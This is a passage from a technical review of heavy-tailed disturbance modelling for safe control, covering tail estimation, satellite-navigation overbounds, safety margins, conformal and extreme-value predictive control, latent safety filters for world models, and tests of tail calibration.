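In principle the data could therefore reveal the limit, but in practice the estimate is very unreliable. Suppose a fit to 100 exceedances gives u = 2.6σ, β = 1σ and ξ = −0.1, which puts the end of the tail at 12.6σ. The standard error of ξ is 0.09. If ξ is one standard error higher, at −0.01, the tail ends beyond 100σ, and if ξ is zero or above, the tail has no end.

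A GPD fit can also give a negative ξ when the distribution has no upper limit. For 10,000 Gaussian values and a threshold that 1% of them exceed, the fit typically gives ξ near −0.09 and an endpoint around 6σ. A controller that treated values beyond 6σ as impossible would be relying on an artefact of the threshold.

The largest value in the log doesn't help much either. In the wall example, 54% of logs with 10,000 steps contain no disturbance beyond 15σ towards the wall, although such disturbances happen about twice an hour.

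The limit therefore has to come from physics or from the design of the machine, for example the stall torque of a steering motor. If an engineer can establish a limit L, the corrected tail probability below L is

[P(X > x) − P(X > L)] / [1 − P(X > L)].

With L at 15σ, this lowers the probability at 10σ from 0.00021 to 0.00015 and hardly changes the probability at 5σ. A bounded disturbance can therefore follow a power law over the whole range that matters to the controller. The limit must also cover every cause of the disturbance. The motor's maximum torque limits the disturbance from a steering fault, but not from another vehicle hitting the car.

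### Overbounds in satellite navigation

When an aircraft lands using satellite navigation, its receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed with at most a very small probability, often around one in ten million or less. If the protection level is larger than the limit for that type of landing, the pilot can't use the system. The calculation requires a probability distribution for each satellite's measurement error, and even a distribution that fits well could understate the risk.

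Navigation engineers therefore use an overbound. For errors that are symmetric around zero, a distribution G overbounds the true distribution F if

P_G(|X| > x) ≥ P_F(|X| > x) for every x ≥ 0.

The definition applies at every distance because the receiver's position error is a weighted sum of the individual measurement errors, Σ sᵢεᵢ, and the weights change as the satellites move. The sum of the overbounds must overbound the sum of the errors.

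This does not follow from the definition alone. Suppose one error is always zero, its overbound is equally likely to be +1 m or −1 m, and a second error is equally likely to be +3 m or −3 m. The true total is always 3 m in size, so it always exceeds 2.5 m. Replacing the first error with its overbound makes the total 2 m in size half the time and 4 m the other half, so the calculated probability of exceeding 2.5 m is only 50%.

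The problem disappears if every distribution involved is symmetric and has a single peak at zero. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation*, give a short proof. Let D(u) be the overbound's tail probability at u minus the true one, and let h be the density of an independent second error. Replacing the first error by its overbound changes the probability that the total exceeds x by

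∫₀^∞ [h(|x − u|) − h(x + u)] D(u) du.

D(u) is never negative. If h falls on both sides of a single peak, the bracket isn't negative either, because |x − u| is at least as close to zero as x + u. The replacement can therefore only raise the probability, and an engineer can replace the errors one at a time.

### Gaussian, mixture, Pareto and Cauchy overbounds

The simplest overbound is a Gaussian with the smallest standard deviation that satisfies the definition. Errors are then easy to combine because their variances add. But a single width has to cover both the core and the tail, so when errors have heavy tails, the Gaussian must be very wide and greatly overstates the probability of moderate errors.

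In the wall example, a Gaussian that covered disturbances up to 20σ would need a standard deviation of 4.95σ, and its probability at 5σ would be almost 100 times the true one.

Such exaggeration can make protection levels needlessly large. In the simulations in *Jackknife ARAIM*, Gaussian overbounds gave a vertical protection level of about 50 m with GPS alone. Adding Galileo satellites, whose errors had heavy tails, raised it to more than 60 m. With non-Gaussian overbounds, the protection level for the two systems together stayed below 40 m.

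A mixture of Gaussians exaggerates less, but the number of components multiplies with each error added. Adding twelve errors with three components each produces 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. Yan and colleagues' 2026 method reduces the mixture to two components after each addition. It keeps the largest width, then chooses the other width and the weights so that the reduced mixture's tail touches the original tail at the current protection level and lies above it everywhere else.

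For one set of twelve simulated errors and an allowed risk of one in ten million, the exact mixture gave a protection level of 29 m, the two-component version 37 m and a single Gaussian 270 m. The Gaussian's level is so high because it has to be as wide as the widest component, which has a weight of only one in 100 million. In the worst case tested, the two-component protection level was 2.2 times the exact one.

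An overbound that is too wide can reduce safety, because it can hide faults. In *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2025) replayed a January 2023 incident in which a GPS satellite's clock drifted. A detector with a mixture-based overbound raised the alarm 30 seconds after the fault began. With a Gaussian overbound, the alarm came nine minutes later.

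The Gaussian–Pareto overbound, which Larson, Gebre-Egziabher and Rife proposed in 2019, is the closest to a spliced model, with a Gaussian core and a GPD tail. Li and colleagues point out that the combination isn't guaranteed to be symmetric with a single peak, so nobody can prove in general that the bound still holds when errors are added together. Its effect on protection levels therefore remains unverified.

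Li and colleagues' own proposal uses a Cauchy distribution in the core and a Gaussian in the far tail. A Cauchy overbound can be narrow and still cover moderately large errors, so it stays close to the data in the core. Further out, its heavier tail makes it far too conservative, so the Gaussian replaces it. In their simulated example, the Cauchy part ends at 12.8 m and the Gaussian part begins at 22.6 m. Between them, the density is constant, which prevents a second peak.

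| Overbound | Core | Far tail | Proof that it survives adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | Yes |
| Gaussian mixture | Narrow Gaussian | Wide Gaussian | Yes |
| Gaussian–Pareto | Gaussian | GPD | No |
| Cauchy–Gaussian | Cauchy | Gaussian | Yes |

For symmetric simulated errors, the Cauchy–Gaussian overbound reduced the vertical protection level by 15% on average compared with a Gaussian. Li and colleagues also tested it on an hour of measurements from Hong Kong, where reflections from buildings made the errors asymmetric, which requires a pair of overbounds, one shifted to each side. On these measurements, the Cauchy–Gaussian pair reduced the protection level on average by 21% compared with an existing non-Gaussian overbound and by over 47% compared with a standard Gaussian pair.

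Much of the improvement in Hong Kong came from the core. The real errors were off-centre by only 2 cm, but the standard Gaussian pair had to shift by 4.5 m each way to cover the uneven tails, while the Cauchy part needed a shift of 5 cm. However, the method needs more parameters than a Gaussian, which is a problem when a satellite has to broadcast them over a narrow channel.

Every proven overbound in the table has Gaussian far tails. These overbounds therefore suit errors whose tails are heavier than Gaussian over the observed range, but none can cover a true power law at every distance.

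### What changes with a learned world model

Satellite errors depend strongly on the satellite's elevation above the horizon, because signals from low satellites pass through more atmosphere and reflect off more buildings. Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore fit a separate overbound for each of 12 elevation ranges, using a month of data. A world model's errors depend on the whole state and action. Dividing each of six components into 12 ranges would give about three million cells, most of them empty.

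An alternative is to divide each residual by the predicted σ(s,a) and fit one tail to all of them. If the scaled residuals have different tails in different situations, this averages the risk on ice with the risk on other roads, as pooling does with a Parzen estimator, so an overbound for the pooled residuals isn't an overbound for driving on ice.

The proof for adding errors also requires independent errors and fixed weights. In an imagined rollout, each error changes the state from which the model makes its next prediction, which changes the distribution of the next error. A learned model can also repeat the same error. The sum of ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, has a standard deviation of 3.2 cm, but if the model makes the same error ten times, the sum has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Most of these overbounds also require errors centred on zero, but a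 network's errors in an unfamiliar state may all be in the same direction.

Rare modes need separate treatment in both fields. A navigation overbound describes errors when the hardware is working. For faults, engineers assign a prior probability to each kind, and the receiver leaves out one or more satellites and checks whether the rest are consistent, which is possible because it usually receives signals from more satellites than it needs. A world model often has no independent measurement of what will happen next, and networks trained on the same log can make the same wrong prediction.

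### From the data to the tail

An overbound that covers every error in a log still depends on an assumption about larger errors. If n independent observations contain no error beyond some distance, the 95% upper limit on the probability of such an error is about 3/n. Li and colleagues had 4,562 measurement errors from Hong Kong, enough to support a limit of about one in 1,500, but their calculations use a risk of one in a billion. The sample gives even less support than its size implies, because errors recorded a second apart are rarely independent.

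Their simulated example shows how such an overbound can fail. The errors come from a known mixture, with 90% from a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 m and 10% from one of 10 m. The fitted Gaussian overbound, which also forms the far tail of the Cauchy–Gaussian version, has a standard deviation of 8.72 m. A Gaussian would need a standard deviation of 10 m to cover this mixture at every distance, so beyond about 37 m the fitted one gives less probability than the true distribution.

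For a single measurement and an allowed risk of one in a billion, the fitted Gaussian gives a protection level of 53 m, but the true probability of a larger error is about ten in a billion. An engineer who knew the 10 m figure could correct the overbound, but nobody knows that figure for real measurements or can get it from a log that ends at 37 m.

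## From prediction to constraint violation: rollouts, safety margins and planners

Controllers mainly use a predicted tail either to set a safety margin, which is the distance the system keeps from a limit, or to generate samples that a planner uses to search for the action with the best predicted outcome. If the tail is too thin, the margin is too small, and the planner favours actions whose dangers the model omits. Both kinds of controller usually look several steps ahead, so we first consider how single-step errors add up.

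### Errors over several steps

In the wall example, the controller fully corrects each displacement before the next disturbance. Suppose instead that it removes only a tenth of the displacement per step. The displacement e then follows

eₖ₊₁ = 0.9 eₖ + wₖ,

where wₖ is the new disturbance. After many steps, e is a weighted sum of all past disturbances, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

A very large sum of Gaussian disturbances most likely comes from several fairly large ones in the same direction, whereas a very large sum of power-law disturbances most likely comes from a single enormous one. Probability theorists call the power-law case the one-big-jump principle. For example, two uncorrected power-law disturbances can carry the vehicle 20σ if either one exceeds 20σ, which has a probability of about 0.00005, or if both exceed 10σ, which is 1,200 times less likely.

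Far out, the tail probabilities of the separate terms therefore simply add up:

P(e > x) ≈ (1 + 0.9^α + 0.9^(2α) + …) · C x^(−α),

where C x^(−α) is the tail of one disturbance. With α = 3, the sum in brackets is 3.7. If the controller halved the displacement at every step, the sum would be 1.14. Stronger feedback makes large displacements rarer, but their probability still falls as x^(−3). Ye and Tang state the general result for linear systems with many state variables: no stabilising linear feedback can make the tail light.

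In rollouts imagined by a Gaussian model, large displacements build up over several steps, so a controller learning from them has time to respond. In the real system, large displacements arrive in one step, before feedback can act, so only the distance already kept from the limit helps. In a chemical reactor that Ye and Tang simulated, the largest disturbance raised the temperature by the same amount under every controller they compared, and only the controller that had stayed furthest below the limit avoided exceeding it.

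The result requires linear dynamics and independent disturbances. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that if the factor 0.9 itself varies at random and is sometimes above 1, even Gaussian disturbances can produce a power-law tail. Nonlinear dynamics can also distort a prediction that starts out Gaussian. *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control* (Burnett and Boone, 2026) studies spacecraft that coast for long periods without measurements. The uncertainty about such a spacecraft's position becomes banana-shaped, so an ellipse based on the mean and covariance misrepresents it. The paper's correction uses the third and fourth moments. It suits mild departures from a Gaussian but would not work for the wall example, where neither moment is finite.

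### What the central limit theorem repairs

If nothing corrects the displacement, the sum of n independent disturbances, each with standard deviation σ, has standard deviation √n σ. By the central limit theorem, the sum divided by its standard deviation approaches a Gaussian as n grows, provided the variance is finite. This does not guarantee that a long rollout corrects the error from a wrong tail in the disturbance model.

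Summing disturbances over many steps makes the centre of the total's distribution nearly Gaussian, but the tails remain much heavier. After 100 steps in the wall example, the probability of a total more than 2 standard deviations towards the wall is within 4% of the Gaussian value. Beyond 5 standard deviations, the probability is about 0.00023, which is 800 times the Gaussian value. That excess shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps. The disturbances would have to accumulate for about 76 days before the excess was as small as the Gaussian probability, and the power law would still dominate further out.

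Feedback stops even this slow improvement, because it shrinks the effect of old disturbances. With the factor 0.9, the last ten disturbances account for 88% of the variance, however long the vehicle drives. If α is below 2, the central limit theorem doesn't apply, and the total has the same tail index as the disturbances.

Dependence between steps can also prevent disturbances from averaging out. Priore, Oishi and Petersen (2022), in *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances*, plan satellite manoeuvres under Student-t disturbances that share one random scale. If a faulty thruster makes one disturbance unusually large, the others are likely to be large too. The sum of any number of these disturbances is still a Student-t variable with the same ν.

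Suppose the vehicle must have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the wall after 100 uncorrected steps. A Gaussian model gives a margin of 37σ. The correct margin is 63σ if the disturbances are independent and 128σ if they share a scale. All three cases have the same standard deviation. The last two also have the same single-step distribution, so a modeller has to examine how residuals are related over time to tell them apart.

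### Comparing safety margins

We now return to the original example, with full correction at every step. The table compares the margins that different assumptions give.

| Basis for the margin | Allowed risk 5% | Allowed risk 1 in 10,000 | True risk at the stricter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.64σ | 3.7σ | 38 in 10,000 |
| Student-t with ν = 5 | 1.3σ | 6.3σ | 8 in 10,000 |
| Two-component Gaussian mixture | 1.4σ | 8.6σ | 3 in 10,000 |
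| True distribution | 1.36σ | 12.8σ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Variance and a single peak | 2.8σ | 67σ | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Variance only (Cantelli) | 4.4σ | 100σ | 1 in 4.7 million |

The Gaussian margin is too short when the allowed risk is below about 1.8%. At an allowed risk of 1 in 10,000, the vehicle passes the limit 38 times as often as allowed. An engineer who tests the margin at 5% won't see this problem, because the vehicle then passes the limit in only 3.3% of steps and the model looks cautious.

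The last two rows assume no particular distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that any variable with a finite variance satisfies

P(X ≥ μ + λσ) ≤ 1/(1 + λ²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.0001 gives λ = 100. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (Priore and Oishi, 2023) uses a sharper inequality for single-peaked distributions, which multiplies the bound by 4/9 when λ is above √(5/3). The paper's full method, which includes collision avoidance between vehicles, also requires finite fourth moments. For a single wall, the inequality needs only the mean and variance, so it applies to the example.

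With σ at 2 cm, the Gaussian margin is 7 cm, the correct power-law margin is 26 cm, and Cantelli's is 2 m. A vehicle that has to keep 2 m from every wall can't use most corridors. The differences grow as the target gets stricter. Cutting the allowed risk tenfold multiplies Cantelli's margin by about 3.2 and the power-law margin by 2.2, but increases the Gaussian margin by only 15%.

Cantelli's inequality holds for heavy tails when α is above 2, so Ye and Tang go too far in calling the variance-based approach invalid for them. But the engineer must know the true variance to apply the inequality, and a variance estimated from a log is usually too low when α is 3.

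A generalised Pareto fit to a 17-minute log typically gives a margin of 12.5σ, very close to the correct one. But an error of two standard errors in the estimated shape can lower the margin to 9σ or raise it to 20σ. A designer who uses the central estimate therefore accepts a substantial chance that the margin is too short.

A rare failure mode makes the required safety margin jump when the allowed risk changes slightly. In the example where a failure throws the vehicle 20σ with probability 1 in 10,000, a margin of 4.3σ is enough for an allowed risk of 1.1 in 10,000, but a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 requires about 19σ. A small error in the estimated failure rate can therefore determine whether the controller leaves room for the failure.

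### Margins from scenarios

Scenario methods use samples instead of the formula. The designer draws N disturbances and chooses a plan that satisfies the constraint under all of them. In the wall example, this sets the margin to the largest sampled disturbance. A margin with a true risk above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^N chance of holding in all N samples. To be 95% confident of a risk below 1 in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 samples, or 50 minutes of driving. A plan with many adjustable actions needs more samples.

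This guarantee holds for any tail, but the margin varies widely from log to log. It is typically 21σ, and it lies between 13σ and 50σ in nine logs out of ten.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the designer draws 30,000 disturbances from the fitted Gaussian instead of from the log, the margin is about 4.1σ and the true risk is 29 in 10,000. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the fit. Online planners are also limited to few samples. With 1,000 samples per decision, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent nine times out of ten, even if the model gives it the right probability.

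Ye and Tang object that the law of large numbers can fail when a disturbance has no finite mean. This affects estimates of average cost, but the share of samples that break a limit still converges because it is always between 0 and 1.

### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from held-out disturbances. If n of them are sorted from smallest to largest and the allowed risk is ε, the margin is the disturbance with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. A new disturbance exceeds this margin with probability at most ε, whatever the distribution, provided the old and new disturbances are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that their order carries no information.

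For ε = 0.0001, the method needs at least 9,999 held-out steps. With fewer, the rank exceeds the number of steps and the margin is infinite. With exactly 9,999, the margin is the largest disturbance in the log, typically 14 or 15σ. The method guarantees a risk of at most ε only on average over the logs the engineer might have collected. In 37% of logs, the margin is too short to meet that target, and in 5% the true risk is at least three times ε.

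The guarantee also averages over situations, so a margin can meet its target overall and still be far too short on ice.

Exchangeability fails when behaviour changes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, point out that a robot breaks this assumption by collecting new data and refining its model as it goes. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which replaces ε by a level that changes after every step:

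εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + λ(ε − missₖ).

Here missₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which widens the next margin. Cao and Bansal use the same rule and state that, over T steps, the share of misses differs from ε by at most about (1 + λ)/(λT) when ε is small. This bound holds for any sequence of errors.

The guarantee is less useful for rare events. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.0001, the permitted difference falls to 0.0001 only after 210,000 steps, or nearly six hours. A single miss also lowers the level to about −0.05. Because the rule sets an infinite margin whenever the level is at or below zero, the controller would have to stay still for the next 17 minutes. The method is better suited to frequent, mild errors. Cao and Bansal aim for misses in 20% of steps and cap the margin.

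### Extreme-value predictive control

Ye and Tang build the power law into model predictive control. Their method assumes a linear system whose matrices the designer knows:

1. Fix a feedback rule, and split the predicted state into a planned trajectory plus an accumulated error.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the large disturbances to estimate the tail index α and scale.
3. Use the one-big-jump rule to find the tail scale Sᵢ of the accumulated error i steps ahead.
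4. Keep the planned trajectory at least (Sᵢ/ε)^(1/α) away from the limit.

The designer computes all the margins in advance, so the controller solves the same kind of optimisation problem as before. The formula is exact only as ε approaches zero.

The first test simulated two chemical reactors in series, with Student-t disturbances of tail index 3. The target temperature was one unit above the safety limit, so the constraint was always active. For an allowed risk of 0.1% per step, a controller with Gaussian margins exceeded the limit in 0.72% of steps, and the extreme-value controller in 0.11%. The benefit was much smaller for an allowed risk of 1%, where the rates were 1.5% and 0.97%.

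The improvement came with worse temperature tracking. The second reactor ran on average 7.06 units below its limit, compared with 3.64 under Gaussian margins, so it was about 8 units from its target temperature instead of 4.6.

The second test simulated a small wheeled robot driving past an obstacle. The robot's dynamics are nonlinear, so Ye and Tang approximated them with a new linear model at each step. The robot entered the safety zone around the obstacle in 32.3% of 300 runs with Gaussian margins and in 3.0% with extreme-value margins. Its closest distance to the edge of the zone averaged 2 cm with Gaussian margins and 22 cm with extreme-value margins.

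The simulations show clearly that a Gaussian margin is too short for these disturbances, but they are a weaker test of extrapolation. The reactor margins came from 20,000 simulated errors, of which about 20 would exceed the correct margin for a risk of 0.1%. Counting the largest errors should therefore have worked nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include that method, scenario margins or conformal margins.

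### Clusters of violations

A single large disturbance can keep a system beyond its limit for several steps. The extremal index θ measures this clustering. Far out in the tail, the average cluster lasts 1/θ steps. For the vehicle that removes a tenth of its displacement per step, θ is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, so a cluster lasts 3.7 steps on average. Slow correction raised the tail probability by the same factor because it makes each episode last longer without adding more episodes.

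Ye and Tang use θ to control the risk of at least one violation over a planning horizon of N steps. With a per-step risk of ε, that probability is about 1 − exp(−θNε). To bring it down to ε, they replace the per-step target by

ε* = −ln(1 − ε)/(θN).

For the reactors, θ was 0.92 and N was 12, so the per-step target fell from 0.001 to 0.000091. The probability of a violation within the horizon dropped eightfold, from 0.0120 to 0.0015. Nearly all of this drop came from dividing the risk among 12 steps. Ignoring the clusters would have given a slightly stricter target of 0.000083.

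For the robot, θ was 0.25, so clustering mattered more. The corrected controller entered the safety zone in 2.7% of runs instead of 3.0%. In 300 runs this is a difference of one run, which could easily be chance. The average clearance grew from 22 to 29 cm.

The theory behind θ also assumes that extreme disturbances all act along one direction in the state space. The simulated reactors don't satisfy this, because independent disturbances hit all four state variables. A learned world model would break further assumptions, because its dynamics are neither linear nor exactly known and its errors tend to repeat in similar states.

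### Planners and missing dangers

A planner compares many actions and can favor those whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Suppose it considers 1,000 action sequences, and ten of them are slightly faster than the rest because they pass a hazard that the model omits. A planner choosing the fastest sequence will always pick one of these ten, while a random choice would do so 1% of the time. The agent in the VizDoom experiment exploited its world model in a similar way.

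In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a small car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted frame. A safety filter trained on such rollouts learns that the region is harmless. According to *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, hallucinated rollouts can also mislead exploration, which produces worse training data and then a worse policy.

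A thin tail has a similar effect without any hallucination. Let the vehicle choose its distance d from the wall. Each σ of distance costs 1 unit per step because the route is longer, and each crossing of the limit costs 10,000. The expected cost per step is

d + 10,000 · P(X > d).

Under the Gaussian model, the best distance is 4.1σ, with a predicted cost of 4.3, but the true cost at that distance is 33. Under the true distribution, the best distance is 8.9σ, with a cost of 12.

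Raising the penalty for a crossing hardly helps. With a penalty 100 times higher, the Gaussian planner moves only to 5.1σ, whereas the right distance is 28σ. The planner multiplies the penalty by the model's probability of a crossing, so any error in that probability carries over into the expected penalty.

### Tail averages

Some planners minimise the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, instead of the overall average. The usual measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), also depends on the model's tail. In the wall example, the worst 1 in 10,000 disturbances average 4.0σ under the Gaussian and 19σ under the true distribution.

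For the worst 5%, the averages are 2.1σ and 2.2σ, so the difference barely affects a planner that uses this common setting. Averaging over the worst 5% can also dilute a rare mode that the model has learned perfectly. A failure of 20σ with probability 1 in 10,000 makes up only 0.2% of the worst 5% and raises their average displacement by less than 0.04σ.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, compared safety filters on a simulated car. A hidden disturbance randomly reversed the steering in one version of the task and pushed the car sideways or lengthwise by a limited amount in another. The filters were based on the expected outcome, the worst of ten samples, CVaR, and their own method, LUCID, which trains an adversary to shift the model's predictions towards the worst plausible next state.

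| Objective | Failures with reversed steering | Failures with pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten samples | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% |

On a real robot arm, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The results show that a controller should not rely on the expected outcome when the same action can turn out well or badly. But none of the simulated disturbances was rare, and all had hard limits.

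LUCID may still miss rare failures because it limits how far the adversary can move a prediction. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is m²/2 when a Gaussian shifts by m standard deviations, or 200 for a shift of 20. In the simulation, Seo and Bajcsy set the limit to cover 99% of held-out trajectories, so a failure that occurs in fewer than 1% of them can fall outside it. They also exclude latent states unlike the training data, which keeps the adversary realistic but can rule out real failures absent from the log.

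### When penalising uncertainty backfires

Many planners add a penalty for model uncertainty, usually measured by the disagreement within an ensemble. In *Learning from World Feedback*, an ICML workshop paper, Wang (2026) tested whether this penalty prevents collisions. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed by lidar. The planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each. Without a penalty, 26% of 200 runs ended in a collision.

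| Signal the planner used | Collisions, low weight | Collisions, high weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

Wang explains the first row by showing where the model was uncertain. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data. Near moving obstacles it was slightly lower than elsewhere, because the robot could predict an obstacle well after seeing it. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that it could predict accurately.

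The evidence that the penalty did harm is moderate, because with 200 runs per setting, a rise from 26% to 34% could be chance. The evidence that it didn't prevent collisions is much stronger, since every other signal reduced them substantially. The best signal had an advantage, because the planner measured distances on a map of the obstacles' current positions and didn't need the world model to predict them.

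Wang limits the claim to systems with hidden variables and abrupt costs such as collisions, and recommends checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. This is sensible but difficult for rare failures, because the recorded outcomes must include some of them.

Other researchers add the outcome to the training loss. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) notes that an underestimated variance can make an unsafe path look safe, so it trains its collision model on NLL plus a term for whether the predicted collision risk was right. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) uses a similar loss for a robot moving through crowds and reports that it predicts the distance to pedestrians more accurately than with NLL alone. However, it scores each prediction by the best of several samples, which doesn't show whether dangerous outcomes have the right probability.

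### Latent safety filters

Seo and colleagues successfully used ensemble disagreement in their filter, UNISafe, which treats a state as a failure if a learned classifier labels it as one or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations. They then trained the filter on imagined rollouts to avoid both kinds of failure.

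In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that used only the classifier, and 20% with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%.

Two differences from the planner in Wang's experiment probably explain the better result. UNISafe ignores uncertainty below its threshold, whereas Wang's planner weighed every small difference in uncertainty against progress towards the goal. UNISafe also has a classifier for familiar dangers, so an obstacle still counts as a danger when it is predictable. Uncertainty is also a better guide to danger when a robot handles blocks than it was in Wang's task, because unfamiliar movements are often the ones that topple the blocks. A version of UNISafe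 trained only on successful attempts, with no failure classifier, still reduced failures to 28%.

Ensemble disagreement can also make a filter too cautious. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm under conditions the world model had not learned. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods compared, but the arm often stalled because frequent disagreement kept triggering the backup policy.

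Neither the classifier nor the threshold protects against large disturbances in familiar states. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe does not account for randomness in the dynamics and optimises for the expected safety violation.

The encoder also limits what the filter can distinguish. Mootz and colleagues point out that if a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent vector, the filter must make the same decision for both. A classifier added to a finished world model can't recover information the encoder has discarded, but a designer can include safety labels in the world model's training loss or train a separate encoder on them.

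Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly by comparing, at each step, the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter rates each action by the least safe state in that region. When the simulated car entered the slippery zone where the ensemble's predictions had failed to diverge, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

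Their guarantee covers how often the error exceeds the radius, and they state that the method does not formally guarantee safety. The method also has to observe an error before it can respond, so it can handle a tyre that keeps sliding over several steps but not a single gust that carries the vehicle into the wall.

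## Testing whether a model has the tail right

A controller gets no warning that its model's tail is wrong, so an engineer has to find the error beforehand, either from held-out data or by searching the model itself. The scores researchers usually report help little because they average over all steps, nearly all of which are ordinary.

### How little a rare event moves an average

In the rare-mode example, a failure throws the vehicle an extra 20σ with probability 1 in 10,000. A model that gives the failure its correct probability and a Gaussian that omits it have mean predictions that differ by only 0.002σ, so the mean squared error is 1.039996 for the correct model and 1.040000 for the Gaussian.

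The average NLL differs by about 0.02 between the correct model and the Gaussian, but only if failures occur in the test data at their true rate. On the 37% of 10,000-step logs that contain no failure, the correct model scores 0.0001 worse than the Gaussian.

Video models usually get a Fréchet video distance (FVD), where lower is better. A network trained to recognise actions turns each real and each generated clip into a list of features. As Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain, the score then compares only the means and covariances of the two sets, as if both were Gaussian. For a single feature it equals

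(μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)².

Suppose one real clip in 10,000 shows a crash, and crashes differ from other clips by 20 standard deviations in this feature. A generator that never produces a crash adds 0.002² + 0.02², or about 0.0004, to the distance. An error of 0.02 standard deviations in the feature's average, perhaps from slightly wrong brightness, adds about the same amount.

FVD also responds weakly to motion. Lee and Kim find that it depends more on how single frames look than on flicker, and Zidan and colleagues cite a result that selecting static videos can halve the score. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used FVD and two similar scores to measure video quality, but relied on annotators to count the missed collisions.

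### Why a better average score isn't enough

A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true distribution, and NLL is proper. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably distinguish between different tails. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. For any λ above zero, the mixture has a heavier tail than the true distribution, yet its expected score approaches the best possible one as λ goes to zero. Expected NLL rises by at most −ln(1 − λ), which is about λ when λ is small.

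A tail that is too thin can also have little effect on expected NLL. Suppose a model matches the wall example exactly up to 10σ, and beyond that its tail towards the wall falls exponentially, with the correct average excess over 10σ. Its expected NLL is only 0.000015 above the best possible, but its probability is 24 times too low at 50σ and more than 60,000 times too low at 100σ.

This happens with real forecasts too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations. One used a logistic distribution, whose tail was too light, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which predicted heavy rain at about the right rate. The logistic forecasts still scored roughly 1% better on average.

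Scoring a model only on the steps where something extreme happened can discredit even the most skilful forecast, according to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If a test consists entirely of skids, a model that predicts a skid at every step gets a perfect score.

### Counts and quantiles

The simplest useful test counts how often the outcome exceeds a threshold and compares this with the model's prediction. Allen and colleagues divide one by the other:

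(number of steps with yᵢ > t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

Here yᵢ is the outcome at step i, t is the threshold, and Fᵢ(t) is the model's predicted probability of an outcome of t or less. The ratio should be close to 1 at every threshold, and a value above 1 means the model underestimates the risk. The formula works even if the predictions change from step to step.

For the vehicle beside the wall, a held-out log of 10,000 steps gives the following counts on average.

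| Threshold | Exceedances in the log | Gaussian prediction | Prediction of Student-t with ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 69 | 13.5 | 29 |
| 4σ | 31 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 5σ | 16 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 10σ | 2 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 |

A count that averages 16 typically varies by about four from log to log, so 17 minutes of driving is enough to reject the Gaussian and almost always enough to reject the Student-t with ν = 5. The test is weaker at 10σ because 12% of logs contain no exceedance.

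A second check concerns the size of the exceedances. For each outcome beyond t, Allen and colleagues compute

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

the share of predicted exceedances that are smaller than the real one. If the model is right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the wall example with t = 3σ, 23% of real exceedances go beyond 5σ, and the Gaussian gives each of those a z above 0.9997. Both checks are necessary. A model that makes every large disturbance ten times too rare can still get their relative sizes right.

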